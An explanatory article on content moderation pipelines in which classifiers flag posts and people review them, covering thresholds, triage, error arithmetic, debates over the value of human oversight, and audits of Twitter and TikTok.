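# Content moderation in which AI flags and people review: workload, errors, bias and transparency

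## How a flag-and-review pipeline works

Content moderation is the work of finding posts that break a platform's rules or the law and deciding what to do about them. A few people can read every post on a small forum, but Facebook has too many for that. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites company figures from the spring of 2023 showing 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer per month.

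Large platforms tend to use a flag-and-review pipeline, a moderation system in which a classifier selects content and a person decides on at least part of what it selects. The classifier is a model that scores how likely each item is to break a given rule. It may be a small model trained for that one job or a large language model working from the text of the rule. If the score passes a set threshold, the system flags the item. When a flagged item goes to a reviewer, the reviewer decides what happens to it. Some reviewers are paid, often through contractors, and others are volunteers, as on Reddit and Wikipedia. Users can also complain about a post. These complaints are called reports rather than flags, but they often go to the same reviewers.

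### Origins

User reports came before automated flagging. Under a 2007 settlement with New York's attorney general, Facebook had to take down pornographic posts within 24 hours of a user reporting them. The employees who did this were soon overwhelmed, according to a 2021 New York Times investigation republished by the NZ Herald, and executives pushed for both automated tools and cheaper outside labour.

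Rule-based filters followed, including AutoModerator on Reddit, a discussion site whose communities have their own volunteer moderators. One of those moderators, Chad Birch, wrote it to help him run a gaming community, and Reddit adopted it across the site in 2015 (MIT Technology Review, *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect*, 2019). AutoModerator looks for words and patterns that the moderators have listed. It stops every post that contains a listed swear word, including posts that quote the word in order to discuss it. Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others. In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), they report that moderators rely heavily on AutoModerator.

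Facebook gave its first public account of using AI against terrorist content in June 2017. *Hard Questions* (Bickert and Fishman, 2017) described software that recognised known propaganda images and an early experiment in which a model learned from text the company had already removed. Facebook still used people to judge context, since a photograph of an armed man waving an ISIS flag could be recruitment material or an illustration for a news story. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) recalls that many platforms quickly adopted automated moderation at the start of the pandemic in 2020. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has since set out a further transition in *Transforming content enforcement with AI*.

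### From upload to score

Before running a model on an uploaded picture, a platform can compare the picture with material it has already judged. It computes a hash, a string of digits that serves as a fingerprint of the file, and looks for the same hash in a bank of known items. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes for terrorist content in late 2016. By the end of 2018, Facebook was hashing audio and text as well as images and video.

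An exact fingerprint no longer matches once someone crops the picture, so platforms also look for near copies and have to decide how similar a copy must be. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) illustrates the difficulty with three images. The first is a misleading headline about public health. The second is a screenshot of that headline with a computer's menu bar across the top, which should be treated the same way. The third looks almost identical, but two changed words make the headline true. The platform needs matching loose enough to catch the screenshot but strict enough to leave the accurate version up.

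Matching also repeats any mistake made in adding content to the bank. The Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that rules on disputed moderation decisions at Meta, gives an example in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. A reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to one of Meta's banks, and the system removed the cartoon wherever it appeared. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board.

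If the picture matches nothing, classifiers score it. At Meta, some teams build general models that recognise what a photo shows or parse a sentence, and other teams turn these into narrower models that predict, for instance, whether a post is hate speech. Based on the score, a separate enforcement system deletes the post, demotes it (shows it to fewer people), sends it to a reviewer or does nothing. This separation means a company can change what happens to millions of posts in an afternoon by moving a threshold, without retraining any model.

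### Two thresholds, three zones

The usual enforcement rule has two thresholds. The system acts automatically on posts that score above the upper one, leaves up posts that score below the lower one without review, and sends the rest to a reviewer. Lykouris and Weng describe this as existing practice. They reason that a reviewer's time does the most good where the classifier's best guess is most likely to be wrong, which under simple assumptions is on borderline posts.

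The right upper threshold depends on how accurate the reviewers are. Bickert and Fishman (2018) wrote in *Hard Questions* that Facebook automatically removed suspected terrorist posts only when the tool was confident enough that it would be more accurate than the company's own reviewers. Specialists still evaluated most posts. The balance has since shifted far toward automation, at least for the platform as a whole. By October 2023, Meta described most of its removals as automatic in *How technology detects violations*.

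Not every pipeline has all three zones. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) distinguishes two situations. When users have reported a post, it is already fairly likely to be harmful, so the system either filters it out automatically or sends it to a moderator. When the system has to screen everything that users create, moderators cannot keep up, so the threshold instead selects posts that look safe enough to skip inspection, and moderators see the rest.

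Posts can also move between zones when the classifier improves. Instagram once removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms because a nudity classifier detected uncovered nipples but failed to detect the words "Breast Cancer", in Portuguese, at the top of the image. Meta improved its systems' detection of such context on the Oversight Board's advice. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send 2,500 posts to reviewers that the system would previously have removed outright.

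Lykouris and Weng think fixed thresholds waste reviewers' time because they treat posts with the same middling score alike. Posts of one type may all be mildly distasteful, while posts of another type with the same average score may be a mix of harmless and vicious. Human review is much more useful for the second type. Fixed thresholds also don't adjust for how many reviewers are working or how many posts are already waiting.

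Their alternative starts from the harm to expect, per unit of time, from leaving a given type of post up, and the cost to expect from taking it down. The smaller of the two is the loss the platform accepts if nobody looks. The algorithm then sends a post to review when

weight × smaller expected loss × time the post will be in circulation > number of similar posts already waiting.

The same post might therefore be reviewed on a quiet morning but not during a surge. Lykouris and Weng prove that under this rule the average loss, measured against a benchmark with the same limited staff, grows roughly with the square root of the longest time a post circulates. If the platform relies only on the classifier or only on people, the loss can grow in proportion to that time. The proof assumes that reviewers always judge posts correctly, but real reviewers make mistakes.

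### The review queue

A post that lands in the review zone becomes what Facebook's engineers call a job. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes the simulator Facebook built to plan its reviewing and explains how jobs move through the system. A job may start from a classifier's flag, a user's report or another job, as when a complaint about a whole page creates separate jobs for its posts. Two users who report the same post at different times create two jobs. Each job goes into a queue with others of the same language, region or suspected violation, and only reviewers with the right skills can draw from that queue. The reviewer can find the post harmless, pass the job to someone else or take action such as removal.

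Ranking items so that limited reviewer time goes to the most urgent ones is called triage. Meta, on a page it updated in November 2024, names three main factors:

- severity: how likely the content is to lead to harm, online or offline
- virality: how quickly people are sharing it
- likelihood of violating: how likely it is that the content does break the rules

Meta says that before it ranked posts this way, its reviewers spent the vast majority of their time on posts that users had reported, many of which were mild or clearly within the rules. Users can still report posts, but software now settles some of those reports without human review.

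The factors can pull against each other, and some formula has to settle the matter. Makhijani and colleagues define the value of a review as the bad experiences it prevents relative to the effort it takes, and estimate it from the predicted number of views, the severity and the minutes a reviewer will need. On that measure a fairly mild post on its way to a million views can outrank a vicious one that ten people will see. One formula they tested multiplies predicted views by a weight for posts about civic matters, health or COVID. Raising the weight got more of those posts reviewed, at the expense of widely seen posts on everything else. Another, for queues with deadlines, sets

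priority = probability that the post needs escalation + α × a term that grows with waiting time.

With a larger α fewer jobs miss their deadline, but the urgent ones wait longer.

Bickert and Fishman reported that ranking by score had helped cut the time that user-reported terrorist content stayed on Facebook from 43 hours in early 2018 to 18 hours by the third quarter. In the same post they argued against judging the company by such figures, because some content gets its views within minutes while other content goes unseen for months. The company had an interest in making that argument, since its median time to act on newly uploaded terrorist content had just risen from under a minute to about 14 hours before falling again. The argument is still sound, and it is why Meta's list includes virality.

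Waits also grow sharply when reviewers are busy nearly all the time. In one worked case, Makhijani and colleagues kept total reviewer hours at 1,660 and moved one queue to a different office. The share of available time that reviewers spent on jobs rose from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average wait for a decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343. A small increase in flags can have the same effect if reviewers have no spare time.

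Volunteer moderators decide for themselves what to review first. On Reddit, users' reports and the posts that AutoModerator has held back appear in a single list, the modqueue. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of how moderators use the modqueue, found no common practice. Some moderators worked straight down the list. Several went first to the posts the filter had caught, to restore any caught by mistake, while another put reports from people ahead of anything from a machine.

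*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes several ways to use large language models in this pipeline. A model can filter out posts that are unlikely to break the rules before they reach a reviewer, or move severe violations to the front of the queue. It can also rate the same posts as the reviewers to check their work. If it does at least as well as they do, it can review the queue in their place.

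### After the decision

If the reviewer takes the picture down, the user normally gets a notice. The Oversight Board holds that users should be told why their content was removed and whether a person or a machine made the decision. Meta also warns some users before they publish. Over 12 weeks in 2023, its systems sent warnings about more than 100 million pieces of unpublished content that might break the rules, so that users could edit or delete them. A user who disagrees with a removal can usually appeal. Meta also uses every reviewer's decision to train its classifiers.

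AI chat services have built much the same pipeline. In August 2025 OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) disclosed that when the company detects users planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team that can ban accounts. The team may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. At that time the company did not refer self-harm cases, to protect users' privacy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives more detail. Classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and lists of blocked terms produce the flags, and a trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's pattern of behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, escalate it or find a violation, and users can appeal. Unlike a Facebook reviewer, who mostly decides whether a public post stays up, an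 OpenAI reviewer has to read a private conversation and judge what the user intends to do.

### Counting right and wrong flags

The amount of work a classifier creates for reviewers, and the share of it that is wasted, depend on a few quantities that are easy to confuse. Suppose a platform gets 1,000,000 posts a day, of which 3,000 break the rules. If its classifier flags 80% of those 3,000 and 2% of the other 997,000, it produces 2,400 correct flags and 19,940 wrong ones.

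Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier flags, here 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags, here 2%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that do break the rules, here 2,400 out of 22,340, or about 11%. So a reviewer will find nothing wrong with roughly eight of every nine posts in the queue, even though the classifier flags only 2% of harmless posts.

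Precision is low because harmless posts outnumber rule-breaking ones by more than 300 to one, not because the classifier is especially bad. Flagging even a small fraction of the harmless posts produces far more wrong flags than correct ones. If 30,000 posts a day broke the rules instead of 3,000, the same classifier with the same error rates would have a precision of about 55%. Overall accuracy is no guide here, since a program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.7% of posts, compared with about 97.9% for the classifier.

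If a reviewer gets through 400 posts a day, 56 reviewers can read all the flagged posts, while reading every post would take 2,500. This reduction in workload is the basic case for the pipeline, and it is large even though only 11% of flagged posts break the rules. However, the classifier misses 600 rule-breaking posts a day, which no reviewer will see unless a user reports them.

The platform can recover some of those by lowering the threshold. The middle row of the table shows the example so far, and the other two rows show invented but plausible settings of the same classifier.

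| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Missed | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.3% | 1,500 | 2,991 | 33% | 1,500 | 12 |
| Middle | 80% | 2% | 2,400 | 19,940 | 11% | 600 | 56 |
| Low | 95% | 10% | 2,850 | 99,700 | 3% | 150 | 257 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 900 more rule-breaking posts and adds about 19 wrong flags for each one. Lowering it from middle to low catches another 450 and adds about 177 wrong flags for each.

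The figure of 400 posts a day is debatable. One former moderator in Texas told the New York Times that he reviewed 500 to 700 posts a shift. Reuters, in *Indian Facebook content monitoring workers complain of low-pay, stress on job* (2019), reported that contract workers in India each viewed 2,000 posts in eight hours on busy days when they were checking for nudity, or slightly more than four a minute. At that speed, 12 people could clear the middle row's queue. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) assumes a more careful process, in which three people independently review every tweet, each at a rate of 100 tweets an hour. The same queue would then need 84 people.

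The same study provides a check on the example's other figures. Trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, almost exactly the rate in the example. The classifiers did worse than the one in the example. With the best publicly available model for each language, about half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores, whereas the example has 80% of violations within the top 2.2%. A threshold set to flag that top 3.2% would have a precision of about 5%. Many of the wrong flags fell on tweets that were profane or aggressive but did not attack a protected group. GPT-5.1, a large language model that Tonneau and colleagues also tried, reached high recall only with very low precision. Hate speech is a hard category, and platforms may have better models than the public ones, so precision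 could exceed the example's 11%, though that figure does not look pessimistic.

Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold in any language that gave both high precision and high recall. They conclude that such classifiers are unfit to remove hate speech on their own but good enough to rank it for reviewers. The distinction matters because a wrong flag in the automatic zone takes down a harmless post, while one in the review zone takes up a minute or so of a reviewer's time, provided the reviewer notices the error. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds at which its classifiers removed content from Israel and Gaza under four of its policies, including those on hate speech and graphic violence. The change reduced the amount of violating material that got through, but the Oversight Board also found that it led to drastic removal of posts that broke no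 rule. One of them showed the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta removed it and then rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score, without human review either time.

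## Three views of what the human reviewer is for

Civil liberties groups and many researchers would say that a person should have looked at the Al-Shifa post before Meta removed it. They want classifiers to find suspect posts and people to judge them. Some scholars of law and technology doubt that a person at the end of an automated process corrects much, and worry that having a person there makes the process look safer than it is. Meta wants AI to decide most cases, arguing that AI now makes fewer mistakes than people do.

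All three views include some role for people. They differ on which decisions people should make and how reassuring it should be that a person made them.

### Machines should sort and people should decide

In April 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argued that the automation that platforms were adopting during the pandemic should be temporary. By July 2026 York and McSherry, who write for EFF, assumed that companies will moderate with AI and asked under what conditions they should. They grant that automation can spare badly paid moderators some horrific material. But they think its failures are predictable, because platforms use it for complex judgements about language, culture and identity at enormous scale.

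York and McSherry make eight recommendations, six for companies and two for lawmakers:

1. Companies should use automation to assist moderators rather than to replace them. Software can flag and rank posts, while people interpret context, handle sensitive cases and improve the system.
2. They should disclose when and how automation enters into their decisions.
3. They should audit their systems regularly for bias, especially in conflict zones, for vulnerable communities and in languages with little training data.
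4. Users should be able to appeal and to supply context, and human moderators should decide those appeals promptly.
5. Companies should regularly assess how their moderation affects human rights and publish the results.
6. They should hold outside vendors to the same principles and audit them.
7. Lawmakers should not require automated moderation, whether openly or in effect.
8. Policymakers should not dictate technical and design choices in order to favour or disfavour particular expression.

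Under the recommendation on appeals, moderators would do more than review the same post a second time. A user who explains that a post quotes an insult to condemn it gives the moderator information that the classifier may never have had. The recommendation on legal mandates may already be out of date in Europe. Enarsson (2025), in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised*, finds that recent EU rules effectively require advanced moderation that combines automation with human oversight.

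Tonneau and colleagues reach a similar position from their audit of Twitter. They argue that moderation without human review leaves more hate up and takes more legitimate speech down. If people make the decisions, the remaining errors are human ones, which Tonneau and colleagues think platforms can reduce with several independent reviews of each post, targeted training and clear guidelines. They expect the fewest errors on extreme hate speech, where their annotators agreed most.

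This division of labour works only if the ranking is good in every language the platform serves, because a post that scores too low never reaches a reviewer. Reviewers also need enough time and information to supply the context the classifier lacks, and a contractor who reviews four posts a minute may have neither.

The reviewers must also judge for themselves. Suppose each of three reviewers is wrong about one post in five. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only about one time in ten. If all three follow the flag, the vote is wrong as often as the flag is, and the platform gains no accuracy by paying them. The annotators in the Twitter audit labelled representative samples of tweets, not a queue that a classifier had already marked as suspect, so we can infer little from their work about how independent reviewers would be in practice.

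There is also some tension over how good the classifier has to be. EFF wants companies to commit to the Santa Clara Principles, a set of moderation standards that allow automated processes to identify or remove content only when there is high confidence in the quality and accuracy of those processes, "whether supplemented by human review or not". On a strict reading, that would rule out a hate speech classifier whose flags are wrong 19 times out of 20, even if it is useful for filling a review queue. A looser reading would require confidence only in how the classifier ranks content. On either reading, adding a reviewer doesn't excuse a bad classifier, a point on which EFF agrees with the critics of human oversight.

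### Human review is a weak safeguard

Whoever chooses the cases for review has considerable power over the outcome. In the worked example of a million posts a day, perfect reviewers could reverse every wrong flag but do nothing about the 600 rule-breaking posts the classifier missed. The company sets the threshold for flagging, and reviewers have no say in it.

The critics also doubt that reviewers do well with the cases they are given. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents about algorithms in public decisions such as bail, welfare and child protection. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, another 14 stress that a person keeps discretion, and the remaining seven require the human contribution to be "meaningful". Green argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection.

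An agency can easily get round a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding someone who signs off on whatever the software recommends. A right to ask for human review afterwards puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know about the right or can't pursue it. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which makes online platforms explain, report and allow challenges to their moderation decisions, now uses similar wording. It requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints and forbids making those decisions solely by automated means. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this may not oblige a human moderator to review each complaint.

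Green argues that real discretion doesn't solve the problem, because people use it badly. They tend to follow automated advice when it is wrong and to overlook problems that the system hasn't flagged. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. People also override the advice at the wrong moments. American judges often depart from the advice of risk-scoring tools, typically to detain defendants who would have been released on the tool's advice, and often more harshly when the defendant is Black. But Green also cites a study of child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

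In policies that call for it, "meaningful" oversight generally means that reviewers understand how the system works, weigh all the relevant information and have the authority to disagree. Green replies that judges already have this authority. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and people keep deferring to algorithms even after training and explicit instructions to check.

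A more general argument is that governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction. The argument is weaker for some kinds of moderation, since a reviewer may well be better than the classifier at recognizing a joke or a quotation. It should become stronger as models improve, because a reviewer has a decent chance of spotting a crude nudity filter's errors but a much smaller chance of spotting those of a system that is usually right.

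Green's second complaint is that human oversight makes poor algorithms acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing so long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that may not change any sentences cannot improve sentencing, which leaves no reason to use it. Oversight also lets agencies and vendors promote an algorithm's strengths, then play down its role when it is criticized. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of its algorithm for sorting job seekers, but when people objected, it described the algorithm as merely a "second opinion".

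Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes what can then happen to the person in the middle. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, which protects the standing of the technology. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

- Automation spreads control over an outcome among designers, managers, software and operators.
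- Responsibility doesn't spread with it. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot controls.
- Long periods of monitoring dull the attention and skills that an operator needs in an emergency.
- When the automation hands over control and the operator fails, "human error" becomes the explanation, and the people who designed the arrangement get less scrutiny.

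Her fullest example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. At the most extreme angle, the computer treated its own readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. American news reports led with the pilots' loss of control. The CNN report Elish quotes didn't mention until its second half that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

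These few cases were chosen to introduce a concept, so they can't show how often operators take undeserved blame. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no sign of a fault apart from patients' complaints of pain, and the story became public only after months of inquiry. Elish expects operators to become crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

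Most moderation errors, by contrast, are small and scattered, and hardly anyone learns which reviewer was responsible. The closest parallel so far is the Colombian cartoon, where Meta could truthfully have blamed a reviewer's error, although its own matching system caused most of the harm.

Neither author concludes that people should leave the process. Elish notes that automation has made flying much safer overall. Green rejects letting algorithms run alone. He wants an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, include experiments showing that people can oversee it, and then get approval from the public or an elected body. He also thinks better design may help, for instance by asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

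Green's scheme is awkward to apply to platforms. He would keep an untrustworthy algorithm entirely out of decisions that need a lot of discretion, which seems to include decisions about hate speech. But he is mostly writing about people who are already in front of an official, such as a defendant awaiting a bail hearing, whose case someone will decide with or without an algorithm. If Facebook turned off its classifiers, most rule-breaking posts would get no decision unless a user reported them. Green's demand for evidence is easier to apply. A platform that cites human review as a safeguard should be able to show how many wrong flags its reviewers reverse.

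### AI should decide most cases

Meta (2026) says that its newer AI systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages, and that it can add capacity in any of them as needed. It expects the systems to respond faster to events and apply the rules more consistently across billions of posts. It also wants them to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content and work in which scammers and drug sellers keep changing their tactics.

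The company also disputes the assumption that people are better at context. One of its examples is a hijacked account, where someone logs in from a new place, changes the password and edits the profile. A person reviewing these changes one by one might find each harmless, but the AI recognised the combination as a threat. The context here is a pattern of behaviour rather than the meaning of a sentence, so the example strongly supports the company's point for fraud but is only weak evidence about satire.

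People would still write the policies, train and evaluate the systems, and make what Meta calls high-risk and high-impact decisions, such as reports to law enforcement and final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta promises that users can still appeal when it removes a post, but not that a person will decide the appeal. EFF wants a person to decide every appeal.

The point about traumatic material is hard to dismiss, but it is weaker than it first appears because, as EFF points out, the people who train the models face much the same exposure. In *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, Heer (2026) quotes the journalist Charles Arthur on critics who object when human moderators suffer trauma and then complain about lost jobs and accountability when AI takes over. Heer agrees that Meta can't win, but adds that it chose to build platforms of this size.

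Meta says it will switch to AI only where the AI has consistently outperformed its existing methods in testing, including comparisons with its most experienced reviewers. That condition is sensible, but an average improvement could hide worse results in some languages. In November 2026 the company said that its systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that figure alongside employees' complaints that the AI misses nuance, particularly outside English. Both could be true. Suppose people make mistakes at the same rate in every language. If AI made 20% fewer mistakes than people in the languages used for 90% of posts, but 50% more in the rest, it would make 13% fewer overall.

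People also have to decide what counts as a mistake. Like Meta's older classifiers, the new models learn from reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, and the tests compare them with experienced reviewers. So even a platform that automates nearly everything needs people who can judge new cases carefully, or it will gradually lose the ability to tell whether its AI is right.

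Even careful people disagree on some questions. Feerst, in *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, warns against mistaking "a subjectivity problem for an accuracy problem". People can agree on whether a picture shows a dog or a muffin, so it makes sense to ask how accurate a classifier is. If 50 people can't agree on whether a post is hate speech, automation only produces the same contested outcomes faster and in greater volume. This also limits what EFF and Tonneau and colleagues can expect from human reviewers. A panel of three would give steadier verdicts, but it wouldn't settle who is right. Meta could reply that treating identical posts the same way has some value even when the rule is disputed. That seems right to me, but it also means that a mistake about one post is repeated for every identical post.

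Finally, outsiders need figures that would reveal a failure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at under 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram. That is a share of everything people post, not of what Meta removes. A platform with a million posts that correctly removed 2,400 and wrongly removed 900 could report the same figure, although more than a quarter of its removals would be mistakes.

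### Where the views part

Five questions divide these positions, and evidence bears on all of them:

- Does triage use people well? The test is how much harm a reviewer prevents in an hour with the classifier's ranking, compared with an hour spent on user reports or on posts in the order they arrive.
- Do reviewers correct the classifier's errors? An overall rate of agreement can't settle this. Some European guidance treats constant agreement as a sign of rubber-stamping, as Green notes, but reviewers who uphold 95% of flags may be deferring to a bad classifier or rightly agreeing with a good one. The uphold rate for wrong flags has to be counted separately.
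- Do errors fall equally on different languages and groups? Human review could narrow the gaps, or widen them if the platform has skilled reviewers only in the languages where its classifier is already good.
- Can outsiders check? EFF wants regular disclosure, Green wants evidence before anyone deploys the system, and Meta publishes figures of its own choosing.
- Does removing the reviewer make things better or worse? Proof that reviewers often defer would not be enough to justify Meta's plan, because a reviewer who catches one wrong flag in five still spares some users a wrongful removal. The AI has to do better than the classifier and the reviewer together.

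## How the work moves from moderators to classifiers

On a small forum, a moderator looks for bad posts, decides which to deal with first and judges each one. On the largest platforms, software now does most of the searching and prioritizing, and it resolves a growing share of the easy cases. People still handle borderline cases and some appeals. They also check samples of the software's decisions and label the examples used to train the models.

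TikTok receives too many videos for people to check every one. In a letter to British MPs, TikTok (2026) reported removing 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, or about 0.5% of everything published. Staff would have had to watch roughly 35 billion videos to find them all. Users could not have reported most of the misinformation videos that TikTok removed, because 93% of them had no views, up from 80% a year earlier.

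A classifier can either just order the queue, so that a person still looks at each post before it is removed, or close cases without human review. The public evidence on ordering is much better than on closing cases, mostly because of the audit of Twitter (now X) by Tonneau and colleagues.

### One day on Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues sampled the 540,000 tweets in their audit from one day in September 2022, when users posted 375 million public tweets, including retweets. The samples covered eight languages and four countries where most tweets are in English, and the annotators applied Twitter's own rules on hateful conduct. The researchers estimate that users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets in the eight languages that day, about 11,000 of them violent. A typical user would come across a hateful tweet about once every two days.

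Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The missing 20% overstates how many Twitter removed, because the data don't separate tweets the company removed from tweets users deleted themselves. Twitter removed 8.6% of the hateful tweets by suspending the accounts that posted them.

Twitter was much better at removing scams and adult content than hateful tweets. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than comparable neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. For hateful tweets, the difference was between 0.2 and 2.8 points, depending on the statistical controls. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate, and hateful tweets with more engagement were, if anything, less likely to. The samples contained few hateful tweets, though, so the researchers could have missed modest differences among them.

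The tweets were posted before Twitter changed owners in October 2022, but the researchers checked which ones were still up in February 2023. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the old management. The old moderation team stayed for roughly the first month after the change and left up even blatant calls for violence, and the estimates don't change when the researchers exclude accounts that the new owners reinstated. We can infer little from this result about how X enforces its rules today.

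### What ranking adds to an hour of review

No threshold made the classifiers available to Twitter good enough to remove tweets on their own, but they could have helped moderators by ranking tweets for review. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. A moderator who reads 100 tweets an hour in the order they arrive will find a hateful one about every three and a half hours. Within that top 3.2%, the same moderator will find four or five an hour, about 16 times as many.

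This is strong evidence that ranking beats order of arrival. It doesn't show whether ranking beats user reports, which would be a tougher comparison because users have already done some of the sorting.

Tonneau and colleagues could not use GPT-5.1 for the ranking because they had it give a single verdict on each tweet rather than a score. They also gave it no worked examples. Newer models may well do better, but part of the difficulty is the category itself. When the trained annotators sorted tweets into hateful, merely offensive and neutral, their agreement was only 0.50 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

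To estimate what ranking could achieve with a real workforce, the researchers simulated a review queue for each language:

1. The best publicly available classifier for the language scores every tweet.
2. The simulation orders the tweets by a combination of that score and the engagement each tweet received in its first ten minutes, meaning likes, replies, retweets and quotes.
3. Moderators work down from the top. With three readings per tweet at 100 tweets an hour, one moderator's eight-hour day disposes of about 267 tweets.
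4. The result is the share of engagement with hateful tweets that prompt removal would have prevented, which stands in for exposure.

The researchers took the number of moderators from X's report under the DSA for August to October 2023. They counted only 31% of these moderators because 31% of manual decisions concerned hate speech.

With that workforce, moderation would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate across the six languages for which X reported staffing. English, French and German users would have seen meaningfully less hate, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have remained effectively unmoderated. About 1,000 moderators would have been enough for a high level of protection in German. Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many for a comparable level, because it had far more tweets and the classifier ranked them less well.

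The 24.5% figure could be too low or too high. It is probably too low for 2022, because it combines tweets from before the takeover with staffing from after the job cuts that followed. The simulation also uses three readings per tweet, which is probably more than platforms require. But the figure could be too high because the simulation ranks tweets partly by early engagement and then measures success by that same engagement. A real moderator can't prevent likes that have already arrived, and can only use them to guess which tweets will spread later. The simulation also assumes that moderators reach the right verdict and act soon after posting.

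Tonneau and colleagues then estimated the cost of preventing 80% of exposure if moderators earned $20 an hour for English and wages of equivalent purchasing power for other languages. English would cost about $66 million a year, or about 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. That would pay for about 1,100 moderators every day of the year, who together would read well under 1% of each day's English tweets. German would cost about $21 million a year, and all eight languages together would cost 7.9% of revenue.

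The researchers compare these sums with the largest fines that regulators can impose. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global turnover, and a German law in force at the time allowed up to €50 million. They conclude that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of technical limits. The claim about resources seems right for English and German. The eight-language figure supports it less well, because it covers only one kind of violation and is not statistically distinguishable from the 10% ceiling.

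A company also has little reason to spend money avoiding a fine it doesn't expect to pay. Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that German tweets were no more likely to be removed than tweets in languages without such a law, and suggest that German regulators may have punished failures of reporting and procedure instead of failures to remove posts.

### Closing the easy cases

In the Twitter simulation, people still make every decision. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a further step at TikTok, where a model now decides some cases itself. The company labels about 200,000 videos a day. It uses the labels to estimate how common each type of problem video is and to train the smaller classifiers that act on uploads. The labels themselves do not lead directly to removals.

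Before automation, one person labelled each video when the rule was clear, as with clickbait. When the rule was more subjective, as with sexually suggestive content, two people labelled each video separately and a third settled any disagreement.

TikTok now uses a multimodal model, which handles both images and text, in these procedures. For clear rules, the system accepts the model's label if its score is above an upper threshold or below a lower one, and sends cases in between to a person. If that person agrees with the model, the label stands. Otherwise, a second person casts the deciding vote. For subjective rules, the model replaces one of the two original annotators.

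TikTok doesn't use a second model as the tie-breaker because models tend to give the same answer, so the extra vote would add little. Quality checkers re-examine a random sample of accepted model labels, at the same rate as human labels. Apart from those samples and any appeals, nobody reviews a label the model was confident about.

TikTok's guidelines can run to tens of thousands of words, and the model overlooked details in them, so the engineers split the guideline on sexually suggestive content into 17 parts and had the model check one at a time. They also gave it 96 worked examples, longer definitions to consult when it was unsure, and a tool for zooming in on part of a frame. With these changes, recall on that guideline rose from 22% to 68%, while precision fell from 97% to 88%. This version takes 10 to 30 seconds per video, compared with 35 to 80 seconds for a person.

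Those precision figures come from a test set in which about half the videos broke the rule, and precision falls when violations are rarer. In the data that TikTok used to train an earlier version of the model, only about one video in ten was a violation. With that share of violations, the same error rates would give a precision of about 47%, so it makes sense that TikTok accepts only the most confident labels.

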